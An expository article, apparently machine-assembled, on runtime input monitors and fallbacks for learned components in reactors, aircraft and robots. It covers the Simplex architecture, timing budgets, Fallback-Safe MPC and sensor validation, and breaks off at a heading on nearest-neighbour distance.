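# Runtime monitors that vet the inputs of learned components in control and instrumentation systems

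## What is a runtime input monitor, and why does a learned component need one?

A runtime input monitor is a function that checks each input to a machine-learning model during operation, before the system relies on the model's output. If the input lies outside the conditions in which there is evidence that the model works, the monitor rejects it and the system uses a fallback. Engineers have proposed such monitors for reactors, aircraft, road vehicles and robots, where a wrong estimate can hurt someone and nobody can verify the model the way they would ordinary software. Nuclear engineers use the terms "environment monitors" and "data supervisors", while much of the machine-learning research on the problem is called out-of-distribution detection.

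### One reading, from sensor to pump

The temperature at the centre of a reactor's fuel has to stay below a limit, but the fuel bundle obstructs any sensor that might measure it. Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023) estimated this temperature with a neural network in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*. They used a computer simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, an American reactor in which two pumps drive liquid sodium coolant through the core. In the simulated accident, one pump loses speed, less sodium flows, and the fuel gets hotter.

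At a given moment in the middle of that accident, one instrument measures the total flow through the core, and another measures the temperature of the sodium in the upper plenum, the space above the core where hot coolant collects. The network uses these two readings to estimate the peak fuel temperature. The monitor then compares the readings and the estimate with the examples used to train the network. If they are close enough to those examples, the monitor lets the estimate through. Otherwise, it blocks the estimate, even if the estimate happens to be right.

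The network is part of a larger control system called Nearly Autonomous Management and Control (NAMAC). *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version that used three plenum temperatures and did not use flow. The system's later steps depend on the network's estimate of fuel temperature. A second network takes this estimate and its rate of change and forecasts, for each available action, the highest temperature the fuel will reach in a 200-second transient. Each action consists of a new speed for the healthy pump and a fuel temperature at which the pump begins to speed up. The system subtracts each forecast from a safety limit, 685 °C in the demonstration, and recommends the action with the largest margin. The healthy pump then speeds up as recommended.

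Every later step depends on the first estimate. If that estimate is 40 degrees too low, the forecasts also start too low, and some pump speeds appear to leave a margin that the real fuel does not have. Lin and colleagues judged that error in this first diagnosis strongly affects the choice of action. The monitor is therefore placed between the network's output and everything that uses it.

Instrumentation means the sensors and the equipment that processes their signals. A cycle like this one, in which measurements determine an action and the action changes the next measurements, is a control loop. The network is the learned component because its behaviour comes from fitting it to examples, called training data, rather than from rules someone wrote. The fallback is what the system uses or does after a rejection. It may be a simpler controller, a conservative value, a shutdown or a human operator.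 In the Simplex architecture, a well-known design of this kind, the fallback is a second controller that engineers have verified. Runtime assurance is the general name for keeping a system safe by checking an unverified part during operation and overriding it when necessary.

### The stated domain and the training data

A monitor needs a definition of acceptable inputs, which can come from engineers or from the training data. Engineers can write down the conditions in which they intend the component to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, say a typical ODD for an aircraft includes an altitude range, lighting conditions, limits on rain, snow and fog, and a geofence (a boundary on the map). An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD). Chen and colleagues trained their network on simulated failures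 in which the faulty pump kept at least about half its speed, so a pump that stops altogether can produce combinations of flow and temperature unlike any in the training data.

In practice the two accounts differ, even though developers are supposed to collect training data that represent the stated domain. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, wrote an ODD for finding a runway during landing and checked the aircraft's position and attitude in each of 12,212 public synthetic training images against it. Only 7,868 images, about 64 per cent, fell inside. An input can also be inside the ODD but poorly covered by the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with road signs. A Chinese sign is outside the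 ODD of a car developed for the European market, but a rare sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it, and the model may still have learned nothing useful about that sign.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Hodge and colleagues stress that its claims are conditional on the operational design domain (ODD). Once the system leaves that domain, the guarantees may no longer hold, and without some form of monitoring, the departure may go unnoticed.

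### Why testing and inspection do not settle the matter

Enough testing before deployment can largely remove the need for an input monitor in ordinary safety software, but not in a learned component. For ordinary software, engineers specify what the program must do on every input, trace each requirement to the part of the design that meets it, and then review and test the result against the specification. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report to the British nuclear regulator, explains why nearly every step of this procedure fails for learned components.

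The first problem is the specification. Developers tend to use machine learning when they cannot write the rule themselves. "Find the people in this image" is a requirement, but it does not define the correct output for every possible image. The training data therefore serve as the specification, along with any gaps and errors they contain. This is less of a problem for the reactor, because fuel temperature has one true value at any moment, and a simulator can calculate it in advance for as many accidents as its users choose to run. During operation, however, no sensor can supply that value.

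Inspection fails for a different reason. Each unit in a network of the kind Lin and colleagues used multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function:

h_j = σ(Σ_i w_ji x_i + b_j)

Here x_i are the inputs, w_ji the weights, b_j the constant, σ the non-linear function and h_j the unit's output. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the error on the training data is small. The fuel-temperature network had only three layers of twenty units, which is tiny by current standards, but no weight in it corresponds to a requirement such as "do not underestimate the temperature while flow is falling". A reviewer could read every weight and learn little about whether the network meets such a requirement. Networks are also harder to repair. An engineer who corrects a faulty line in a conventional program can usually show that the rest is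 unaffected, but retraining a network may change its output on any input, and Adelard concludes that the tests then have to start again.

The remaining option is testing, which is difficult partly because there are so many possible inputs. Chen and colleagues note that most training sets can have ten or more input features. Ten features, each tried at a hundred values, make 10^20 combinations, and testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years. For a greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. The reactor network has only two inputs, so an engineer could test it on a fine grid.

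Testers of ordinary equipment also cannot try every input, so they interpolate. If a thermostat works properly at 20 degrees and at 22, they assume it will work at 21. Adelard objects that the output of a learned model is often a poorly behaved function of its input, with edge cases and artefacts between the tested points, so two good results do not show that the model will behave properly between them. The model's own confidence score does not reliably reveal such cases, because neural networks can give wrong outputs with high confidence, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*.

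The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* lists robustness, the absence of "unintended behaviour" and the limits of human comprehension among the main challenges. According to Stefani (2026), the agency's guidelines require an applicant to show that verification has covered the whole operational design domain (ODD). But an ODD is often just a list of conditions, and Stefani sees a fundamental gap between writing that list and showing that verification covers a space with many dimensions.

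A test campaign still gives statistical evidence about inputs like the ones in the test. If a network is right on 99.9 per cent of test readings, it should do about as well in service, provided that the readings in service arrive in similar proportions. The monitor is an attempt to enforce that condition by checking whether each input belongs to the region that the evidence covers. It does not have to produce the right answer; a trustworthy function that could do so would replace the model. The model can still be wrong inside that region, and the monitor can misclassify an input.

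A monitor can miss a detection by accepting an input it should have rejected, or raise a false alarm by rejecting an input on which the model's output was usable. Missed detections are trivial to prevent if false alarms don't matter. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) considers a monitor so strict that it raises a warning on every input, which makes the network safe but its performance bad. Even that safety depends on the fallback, since an aircraft that rejects every camera image still has to land by some other means.

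### Inputs, internal state and outputs

A runtime monitor can observe a learned component's inputs, its outputs or its internal state. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) already described all three kinds, which Adelard calls environment, behaviour and health monitors. Adelard is guarded about how far a safety argument can rely on any of them.

An input monitor checks the data going into the model, and often readings from other sensors that show the conditions in which the data were collected. An internal-state monitor reads values from inside the network, such as the activity of a late layer, and checks for patterns that did not occur when the model was right. An output monitor checks the model's result, and might reject a fuel temperature that is physically impossible or a runway that jumps across the image from one frame to the next.

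An input monitor can reject an input before the model runs, and when it checks written limits on position or altitude, engineers can verify it by conventional means. The research literature does not clearly separate input monitors from other monitors, because many methods called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection read the model's internal values or outputs. Dario and colleagues would reserve the term "OOD detection" for methods that examine only input data, because an unusual internal signal may come from a strange input or from the model mishandling a normal one, and an engineer cannot tell which from the signal alone. By that definition, Chen and colleagues' data supervisor is a hybrid, since it uses the network's estimate along with the two sensor readings.

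Real designs often combine these kinds of monitor because each misses some problems. In the runway system that Dario and colleagues built, the first monitor takes the aircraft's position and attitude, which would come from satellite navigation and inertial sensors in flight, and checks that they lie within a cone of normal landing approaches. Fog on the camera image doesn't affect those values, so a second monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and quantity of edges, and rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training set. Both monitors can pass an ordinary-looking image that the model still gets wrong, so a third compares the network's internal values with those recorded during correct detections.

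Lin and colleagues' reactor system had a different kind of late check, a discrepancy checker that compared the plant's state with the expected state after a pump action. If the two differed by more than a set amount, the system alerted the operator and recommended an emergency shutdown. Such a check can catch errors from any cause, including ones that no input monitor could detect, but only after the pump has changed speed.

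### Gates, drift checks and alarms

An input monitor, in this sense, gives a verdict on each of a learned component's outputs in time to stop the system from using it. Plants that use learned components also need a slower check for drift, which Adelard's examples attribute to causes ranging from large changes in how a plant operates to the gradual degradation of a sensor. For example, the networks in *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Measurement and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors* (2024) learned from four fuel cycles of plant data to predict the readings of neutron detectors in the core, so that a prediction can replace the reading of a failed detector. A new fuel design or a different strategy for controlling the reaction could substantially change the data for a whole fuel cycle. Engineers who compare each month's inputs with the training data might discover this and retrain the network.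 Until they do, the system uses every prediction unless an input monitor stops it.

A high-temperature alarm compares a quantity with a limit and warns the operator about the state of the plant. An input monitor instead checks whether there are grounds for trusting the model, so one can give a warning when the other does not. Chen and colleagues' training data consist of simulated pump failures, so their monitor may correctly accept a reading taken during an accident of that kind, when the network's estimate is needed most. After a change of fuel, the same monitor might reject readings from a plant that is running well.

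## Where does the monitor sit in the loop, and what takes over when it rejects an input?

A machine keeps running after its input monitor rejects a reading, so something still has to control it. The reactor's healthy pump keeps turning, and an aircraft keeps rolling down the runway even when its position estimate is unusable. Much of what engineers know about taking over safely comes from the Simplex architecture, which they devised in the 1990s for a different problem.

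### The Simplex architecture

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents Simplex, a way to replace the software of a running factory or radar without stopping it. Many plants kept outdated control programs because a faulty replacement could halt production. Simplex keeps a trusted controller beside the new one and evaluates the new one by its effect on the plant. Taking a majority vote among three computers did not solve the problem, because two running the old program outvote one running an improved version, and two with the same bug outvote the third. In one demonstration of Simplex, audience members inserted bugs into the control program of a computer balancing an inverted pendulum, but the bugs could not make the control worse than it had been before the change.

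Sha set out the principle in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", and Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

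A Simplex system has a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, and a simpler safe controller that engineers have verified. A decision module sits between the two controllers and the actuator, such as a motor, valve or brake. At each control step:

1. The decision module reads the state of the plant, for example its position and speed, and the action that the high-performance controller proposes.
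2. It predicts the state that this action would lead to.
3. If the safe controller could still recover from that state, the module passes the proposed action to the actuator.
4. Otherwise it passes on the safe controller's action, and keeps doing so until the plant meets a condition for switching back.

Under Sha's rule, the module rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others, so it does not have to work out whether the proposed action is the right one.

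The states from which the safe controller can recover form the recoverable set. This set is smaller than the set of states that break no safety limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate the difference with a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brake can stop it in time. If a car approaches a wall at speed v, has distance d left and can brake at a rate b, it is recoverable when

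v² / (2b) ≤ d

Suppose the car moves at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The decision module acts every 0.1 seconds, and the car covers 2 metres in that time. At 26 metres from the wall the car is still recoverable, but one more step at the same speed would bring it to 24 metres, so the module has to brake at 26 metres. If it waits for the next step, the car will hit the wall at 4 metres per second with its brakes fully on.

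The module must switch to the safe controller while the plant is still inside the recoverable set, because the controller's verification does not apply outside it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to leave a margin for this. Engineers shrink the recoverable set by an amount based on the state's maximum rate of change and the length of a control step, and the module switches when the plant leaves the smaller set.

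Few plants have a recoverable set as simple as the car's. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) uses an ellipsoid, the set of states with xᵀPx < 1, where x lists the plant's deviations from its target and P is a matrix that engineers calculate in advance. The decision module then only has to compute xᵀPx and check that it is below 1. Another method is to simulate the safe controller's manoeuvre from the current state and check where it leads. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter does this, with the pilot as the "high-performance controller". The system projects a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, and carries out the manoeuvre if the projected path meets the terrain or a buffer above it.

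The guarantee holds only if the safe controller and the decision module run correctly. Sha therefore also requires that both always run on time and that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt them.

### When the trigger is a suspect input

An input monitor sits beside the model, earlier in the loop than a standard decision module. The decision module needs information about the plant's state, and the monitor rejects an input when that information is in doubt, even if the plant itself is in good condition. The monitor's verdict doesn't indicate how close a hazard is.

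*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) studies a simulated aircraft that taxies using a camera. A network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and which way it points. Suppose it starts to rain and the monitor rejects the images. Because the only position estimate comes from the network, the decision module cannot confirm that the aircraft is on the centreline, even if it is, and the safe controller cannot steer back to it. The aircraft can still brake to a stop using a speed measurement that does not depend on the camera.

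After the monitor rejects an input, the fallback must work with the remaining measurements, and engineers have to calculate its recoverable set on that basis. They cannot rely on a controller verified with exact position data if the position came from the rejected model. Sinha and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that some fallback, such as handing over to a human, is always safe. A delivery drone that lands as soon as its vision fails, for example, may come down on a road.

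In standard Simplex, the high-performance controller may take the plant close to the edge of the recoverable set, because the decision module can calculate where the edge is. A suspect input, however, can trigger the switch at any moment, so the plant has to remain recoverable throughout, with enough margin to absorb the effects of a bad estimate until the monitor detects it.

### Enough time to recover

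The basic timing condition is

detection latency + switching time + recovery time < time to the hazard

Detection latency runs from the first bad input to the monitor's rejection. Switching time runs from the rejection to the fallback's first command at the actuator, and recovery time runs from that command until the hazard can no longer occur. The time to the hazard is also measured from the first bad input, and must allow for the worst effect the model's output could have in the meantime.

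Suppose a hazard is 2.0 seconds away. If the monitor needs 0.5 seconds to detect the bad input, switching to the fallback takes 0.1 seconds, and the fallback needs 1.0 second to recover, the full response takes 1.6 seconds, with 0.4 seconds to spare. If the monitor needs 1.2 seconds instead, the response takes 2.3 seconds and the fallback finishes 0.3 seconds too late, even if the monitor has never missed a bad input.

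This sum treats the hazard as an event at a fixed time, such as a train's arrival at a level crossing. Braking delays a car's collision, so the car's designers would compare distances instead. The car in the earlier example travels 12 metres at constant speed during the 0.6 seconds of detection and switching, then needs 25 metres to brake. It therefore has to be at least 37 metres from the wall when the first bad input arrives, and further away if the model might accelerate the car during those 0.6 seconds.

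Detection latency is usually longer than one check takes, because an input may have to wait for the previous check to finish. If checks run one at a time and each takes 0.25 seconds, an image that arrives just after a check starts waits almost 0.25 seconds for its own check to begin, and its result comes almost 0.5 seconds after it arrived. The 0.5 seconds in the example are therefore enough for a detector that takes 0.25 seconds per image. A detector that accumulates evidence over several readings has to fit them all into the same 0.5 seconds.

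*Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (Yuhas, Feng and colleagues, 2021) shows what happens when a monitor's rejection comes too late. A small robot drove towards an obstacle 70 centimetres away. Images of a clear lane counted as familiar and images of a blocked lane as unfamiliar, and a rejection stopped the motors. The robot hit the obstacle in 5 of 40 runs. In all five, an image taken before the impact scored above the detector's threshold, but the result came after the crash. A test that measured only accuracy would have counted these as correct detections.

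A typical check took about half a second on the robot's Raspberry Pi computer, but the last two checks before one of the collisions took 1.2 and 1.3 seconds. Yuhas and colleagues suspected that the delays came from the operating system, which did not guarantee when a task would finish. The slowest check matters more for the timing condition than the average one. They also calculated that a lower threshold would have stopped the robot earlier but caused more stops with nothing nearby.

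The monitor and the model may also compete for the same computer. In a follow-up demonstration, *Demo Abstract* (2022), researchers dropped confetti in front of a similar robot to imitate snow. The detector always responded within 0.8 seconds and the robot stopped in time, but the object-recognition network became much slower because the three tasks together used almost all of the processor and memory. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) therefore treats the choice of detector and the braking system's deadlines as one design problem. Its two networks had to take turns on one graphics processor, and no design was feasible at one of the sampling rates it compared.

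A fallback can also start too early. In a 1995 study of ground-collision avoidance, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of Auto GCAS concluded from this that pilots would not regard a recovery as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

### Fallbacks for control and for measurement

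If the model chooses actions, the fallback has to supply one. A verified safe controller can keep the plant running, provided it still has the measurements it needs. This option also takes the most work, because someone has to design the controller, verify it and calculate its recoverable set.

Holding the last accepted command requires almost no resources and can cover a few control steps. How long it remains safe depends on the plant. An aircraft that taxies at 5 metres per second while pointing 7 degrees away from the centreline drifts sideways by about 0.6 metres every second. If it starts on the centreline and must stay within 6 metres of it, it has about ten seconds, including the time it needs to stop.

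Shutting down is a good fallback only where the stopped state is safe. Sha and colleagues made the safety controller optional for fail-safe equipment, which causes no damage when it fails. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane in flight cannot, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a holding circle for aeroplanes and a safe orbit for spacecraft. A reactor is somewhere in between, because an emergency shutdown ends the chain reaction but the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling.

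If the model supplies a measurement, the fallback has to protect whatever uses that measurement. One option is to substitute a conservative value. Suppose the last accepted estimate of the fuel temperature was 640 °C, and analysts have shown that the fuel cannot heat up by more than 2 °C per second in the accidents under consideration. After ten seconds the system would assume 660 °C, and after 22.5 seconds it would have to act as if the fuel had reached 685 °C, the limit in Lin and colleagues' demonstration. This calculation depends on the accuracy of the last accepted estimate. It also works only if erring in one direction is clearly cautious, which is not true of the water level in a steam generator, where both too much and too little are problems.

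A second instrument is better if there is one that does not depend on the rejected inputs. No sensor measures the peak fuel temperature, so the substitute would have to be a cruder calculation from other readings, with a wider margin for error. In the boiling water reactors of the previous section, the network's prediction already replaces the reading from a failed neutron detector, and rejecting it leaves only the readings from neighbouring detectors.

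The system can also declare the reading invalid. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that a learned component should report "unknown" or a degraded status when its assumptions fail, so that later components do not treat a doubtful value as fact. Those components then need a rule for handling an invalid reading. A protection system that shuts the plant down when two of four channels demand it might count an invalid channel as a vote for shutdown, so that only one more is needed, or it might leave the channel out and require two votes from the remaining three. Counting the invalid channel as a vote makes unnecessary shutdowns more likely, while leaving it out makes the system more likely to miss a real emergency.

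An operator can be the fallback for either kind of model, but the switching time then includes the time the person needs to notice the rejection, understand it and act. In the example with a hazard 2.0 seconds away, detection and recovery leave half a second, which is too little time for a person to do this. Lin and colleagues' reactor system forecasts temperatures over 200 seconds, so a handover may be reasonable there. The operator should be able to see that the reading is invalid, because a frozen number on a display looks the same as a steady one.

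Even a trained operator may be unable to respond. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, and the student did not respond to cockpit warnings or three radio calls from the instructor. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Pilots can switch this system off, and one told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to do so. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", and Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to its acceptance.

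### Planning so that a fallback stays within reach

The monitor can reject an input at any time, so a system that waits until then to look for a safe fallback may have none left. Sinha and colleagues' Fallback-Safe MPC therefore changes how the system behaves before anything goes wrong. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the plant to plan a short series of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again. Fallback-Safe MPC makes two plans at every step.

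The nominal plan carries out the task using the network's estimates. The fallback plan uses only measurements that do not depend on the network, and it has to end in a recovery set, a group of states in which a simple policy can keep the system safe indefinitely without the network. For a drone, this might be any state in which it has landed somewhere other than a road and its motors are off. The planner accepts a fallback plan only if every state along the way stays within the safety limits under the worst wind and estimation error that the designers allow for.

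The two plans must begin with the same action. If the monitor rejects the next image after the drone takes that action, the drone continues with the second action of its fallback plan, so it never has to plan an escape from a bad estimate. If the monitor accepts the image, the drone makes two new plans.

The designers must choose how large an estimation error the plans should tolerate. With a large tolerance, both plans need wide margins all the time, while a small one makes the system switch to the fallback more often. For the taxiing aircraft, Sinha and colleagues tolerated errors of up to 1.3 metres in position and 7 degrees in heading. In their work, a missed detection is an estimate whose error exceeds this tolerance before the monitor raises an alarm.

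They set the alarm threshold from 100 simulated runs in which they knew the true position. For each run in which the estimate went out of tolerance, they recorded the monitor's anomaly score at the moment this first happened. If a new run takes place under the same range of conditions, its score at that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of the recorded scores. A threshold that catches nearly all the recorded faults should therefore catch nearly all new ones, and the probability of a miss is at most

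δ + 1/(N + 1)

where δ is a rate that the designer chooses and N is the number of recorded faults. For a total risk of 5 per cent, N has to be at least 20, or the monitor simply raises an alarm on every input. The bound weakens if conditions in service differ from those in the recorded runs.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground where it was not allowed to land. A drone using Fallback-Safe MPC slowed down on the near side and crossed only once it had found a plan for landing on the far side. A drone that looked for a fallback only after losing its vision came down in the strip. Sinha and colleagues gave the drones a perfect monitor, so these simulations tested only the planning.

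The aircraft simulation tested the planner and the monitor together. The network had learned from 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, and then had to work at other times of day and in rain and snow. Over 900 test runs, missed detections stayed within the calculated bound, and the monitor raised almost no alarms in runs where the estimate stayed within tolerance, even at a permitted risk of 5 per cent. At a permitted risk of 10 per cent, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80 per cent of the runs in which it stopped, it would have failed without the fallback. In the rest, the bad estimate that made it stop would have done no harm.

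These results are good, but they all come from simulation. The guarantee also assumes that the fallback's own measurements are always accurate, so it would not cover a fault that affected both the camera and the speed measurement.

### Recoverable regions built during operation

If the recoverable set is too small, the decision module will take control from the learned component unnecessarily. Engineers often calculate a single set that must hold under all operating conditions, which makes it small. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that builds the set during operation for the conditions the system is about to meet, and tests it on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path.

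A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it is certain to bring the system back to its target. For the robot, this region depends on how sharply the path bends. Jäger and colleagues divided the possible bends into narrow ranges and calculated a region for each range in advance, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each safe controller. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature of the path ahead and permits only states that are in the regions for all the bends it might meet during a recovery. On a gentle stretch it can ignore the regions for sharp bends, so the permitted region is larger.

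The robot also has two safe controllers, a slow one with a larger region and a fast one with a smaller region. The learned controller keeps running as long as at least one safe controller could recover from the predicted state. If neither could, the decision module switches to the last one that passed this test. During the recovery, it can switch to the fast controller once the robot is inside that controller's region.

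In 1,000 simulated runs with deliberately reversed steering, the robot never strayed more than 0.97 metres from the path. The gain over a single safe controller was modest. The robot drifted an average of 0.44 metres before the module intervened, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the two controllers on their own.

These simulations used the same equations of motion as the calculation of the regions, but the real robot did not follow those equations closely. When the module looked only one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead, the robot strayed by up to 11 metres. With ten steps, each safe controller kept the robot within the limit when used alone, but the combination of both exceeded the limit in three interventions, by up to 11 centimetres. The combination had done better in the ideal simulation but did worse on the hardware because the module sometimes switched directly to the faster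 controller. Only a look-ahead of fifteen steps kept the robot within the limit in every configuration.

The robot then drove an urban track three times under a neural network trained on human driving, with a look-ahead of twelve steps. It stayed within 0.41 metres of the path and needed about one short intervention per run. The decision module took at most 4.1 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control step. But the calculated regions made the robot safe only with a look-ahead that the researchers had found by trial, and Jäger and colleagues propose including wheel slip and actuator delay in future calculations. Their module also relies on the robot's estimates of its position and the path's curvature, so a system that got these from a learned component would still need an input monitor.

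### Letting the model back in

If the system returns control to the model as soon as the trigger disappears, it may switch back and forth many times a second, which engineers call chatter. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chatter can wear out actuators and interrupt other equipment. An input monitor can cause the same problem when its score hovers around the threshold, for example in light rain.

One remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for switching back than for switching away. A monitor might reject an input when its anomaly score rises above 0.8, but readmit the model only after the score has stayed below 0.6 for five seconds. Jäger and colleagues return control only when the robot is well inside a small region around its target, although the exact size of this margin made little difference in their simulations.

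Another remedy is to latch the fallback, so that it stays in control until a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS releases control when the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Other systems wait for a fixed time, or until a person investigates the problem and hands control back. Fallback-Safe MPC never returns to the model during a run, because its statistical guarantee covers only the first fault.

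The condition for returning to the learned component after a rejection should cover both the inputs and the state of the plant. Several acceptable inputs in a row do not show that the fallback could recover the plant if the next input were bad. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module switches back only when the system is "safe and stable". The fallback may also have moved the plant away from the conditions the model was trained on. Chen and colleagues' network learned from simulated pump failures, so after an emergency shutdown its monitor might keep rejecting readings from a reactor that is cooling down normally.

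The procedure that Sha and colleagues described in 1995 for installing new software would also work for readmitting a model. The new program receives live data and calculates its outputs, which the system monitors but does not use. Once the outputs have settled, the system switches the old program off and the new one on. Where the fallback has instruments, a rejected model could run in the same way until its estimates agree with them. If the monitor soon rejects the model again, the problem is probably still there, and the system should keep using the fallback until someone has found the cause.

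## How does a monitor judge a single reading?

An input monitor can start with the automatic checks that engineers applied to sensor readings long before control loops included neural networks. These checks test whether a measurement is believable. A monitor for a learned component must also test whether the training data contained similar measurements, because an accurate reading can come from an accident that nobody simulated.

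### Checks on the sensors

The simplest check compares a reading with fixed limits. The manual for temperature and salinity sensors from IOOS, the American ocean-observing programme, sets out two pairs of limits (IOOS, 2020). A value that the sensor cannot physically output fails. A value outside a narrower range, which the operator chooses from local knowledge, gets the flag "suspect or of high interest" rather than failing, because an extreme reading may be a real event. The limits can also vary by season. A sea temperature of 25 °C is within the manual's example worldwide range (−2.5 to 40 °C) but outside its example spring range (12 to 18 °C).

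A rate-of-change check compares each reading with the one before it. If the sodium in a reactor's plenum cannot warm by more than 2 °C per second, a jump of 15 °C in one second is a fault in the instrument or its wiring. A stuck sensor passes both checks, so the manual adds a test for values that stay exactly the same for too long. Another test in the manual detects single spikes by comparing a reading with the average of its two neighbours. That test must wait for the next reading, which adds to the detection latency.

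All these tests need thresholds, which IOOS advises operators to base on historical knowledge or recent statistics. Even with good thresholds, the tests can miss a sensor whose calibration shifts slowly over months, because its readings never jump and may never leave their allowed range. IOOS believes automatic real-time checks most likely cannot detect this drift.

Redundant sensors help detect drift because they measure the same quantity and should agree. Suppose four thermometers in the same pipe read 519, 520, 521 and 534 °C, and the permitted deviation is 4 degrees. Their average is 523.5 °C, so comparing each sensor with the average would flag both the bad sensor and the good one that reads 519. A better procedure finds a subset of sensors that agree with each other and compares the rest with that subset. Here three sensors agree on about 520 °C, and the fourth is 14 degrees away. *On-line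 power plant signal validation technique utilizing parity-space representation and analytic redundancy* calls this a parity-space method, and Westinghouse (2025) uses a parity-space average to expose a drifting transmitter. A report for the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes plotting each channel's deviation from the best estimate over a whole fuel cycle to make slow drift visible.

According to Eggers and Anderson (2023), in *Twenty Years and Counting*, the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has used such methods for online monitoring of its instruments, with regulatory approval, since 2005.

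Where there is no second sensor, a physical relationship can take its place. PNNL's *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, from an American national laboratory, describes comparing a measurement with the value expected from other plant readings. In steady running, for example, the heat that coolant carries out of a reactor core is

Q = m c (T_out − T_in)

where m is the mass flow, c the coolant's specific heat, and T_in and T_out its temperatures on entering and leaving. If the plant measures power, flow and inlet temperature, it can calculate the outlet temperature and compare the result with the thermometer. The calculation has its own assumptions, and a version for steady running will raise false alarms while the plant is changing quickly.

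### Two signals in range that cannot occur together

Limits on individual signals ignore the relationships between them. Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, trained a version of the fuel-temperature network on simulations in which the total flow ranged from 263 to 488 kilograms per second and the plenum temperature from 488 to 569 °C. Suppose the instruments show 480 kilograms per second and 565 °C. Both values are in range, but a strong flow keeps the plenum cool, so the highest temperatures occur at the lowest flows. If the sodium enters the core at 370 °C, the heat balance gives a power about 60 per cent higher than at full flow with a plenum at 488 °C. Unless the power has risen that much, one of the instruments is wrong.

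In *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins*, Wang, Lin and Dinh (2023) decided against range checks because a disturbance to one input can violate the physical laws that relate the inputs, even while every value stays within its limits. Their version of the network had twelve measured inputs, including flows, temperatures and pump speeds.

The Mahalanobis distance is a standard way to take such relationships into account. It measures how far a reading x lies from the mean μ of the training data, relative to how the data vary:

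D = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

S is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each signal and how much each pair of signals varies together. With a single signal, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. When two signals tend to move in opposite directions, a departure from the mean that follows this pattern gives a smaller D than one of the same size that breaks it.

Suppose flow and plenum temperature have a correlation of −0.95. A reading with flow 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and temperature 1.5 below has D ≈ 1.5. A reading with both 1.5 standard deviations above their means has D ≈ 9.5. Separate limits of two standard deviations on flow and temperature would pass both readings, while a limit of 3 on D would reject only the second, which goes against the correlation.

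The covariance matrix describes the training data as a single elliptical cloud, which is often wrong. A plant might run at low or full power and pass quickly through the states between. The mean of its data then lies in a region where the plant rarely runs, yet a reading there has a distance of zero. Chen and colleagues distinguish readings that are "externally far", beyond the edge of the data, from ones that are "internally far", in a gap within it. To detect both, their method measures the distance to the nearest training example rather than to the mean.

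### LADDR: distance to the nearest training example

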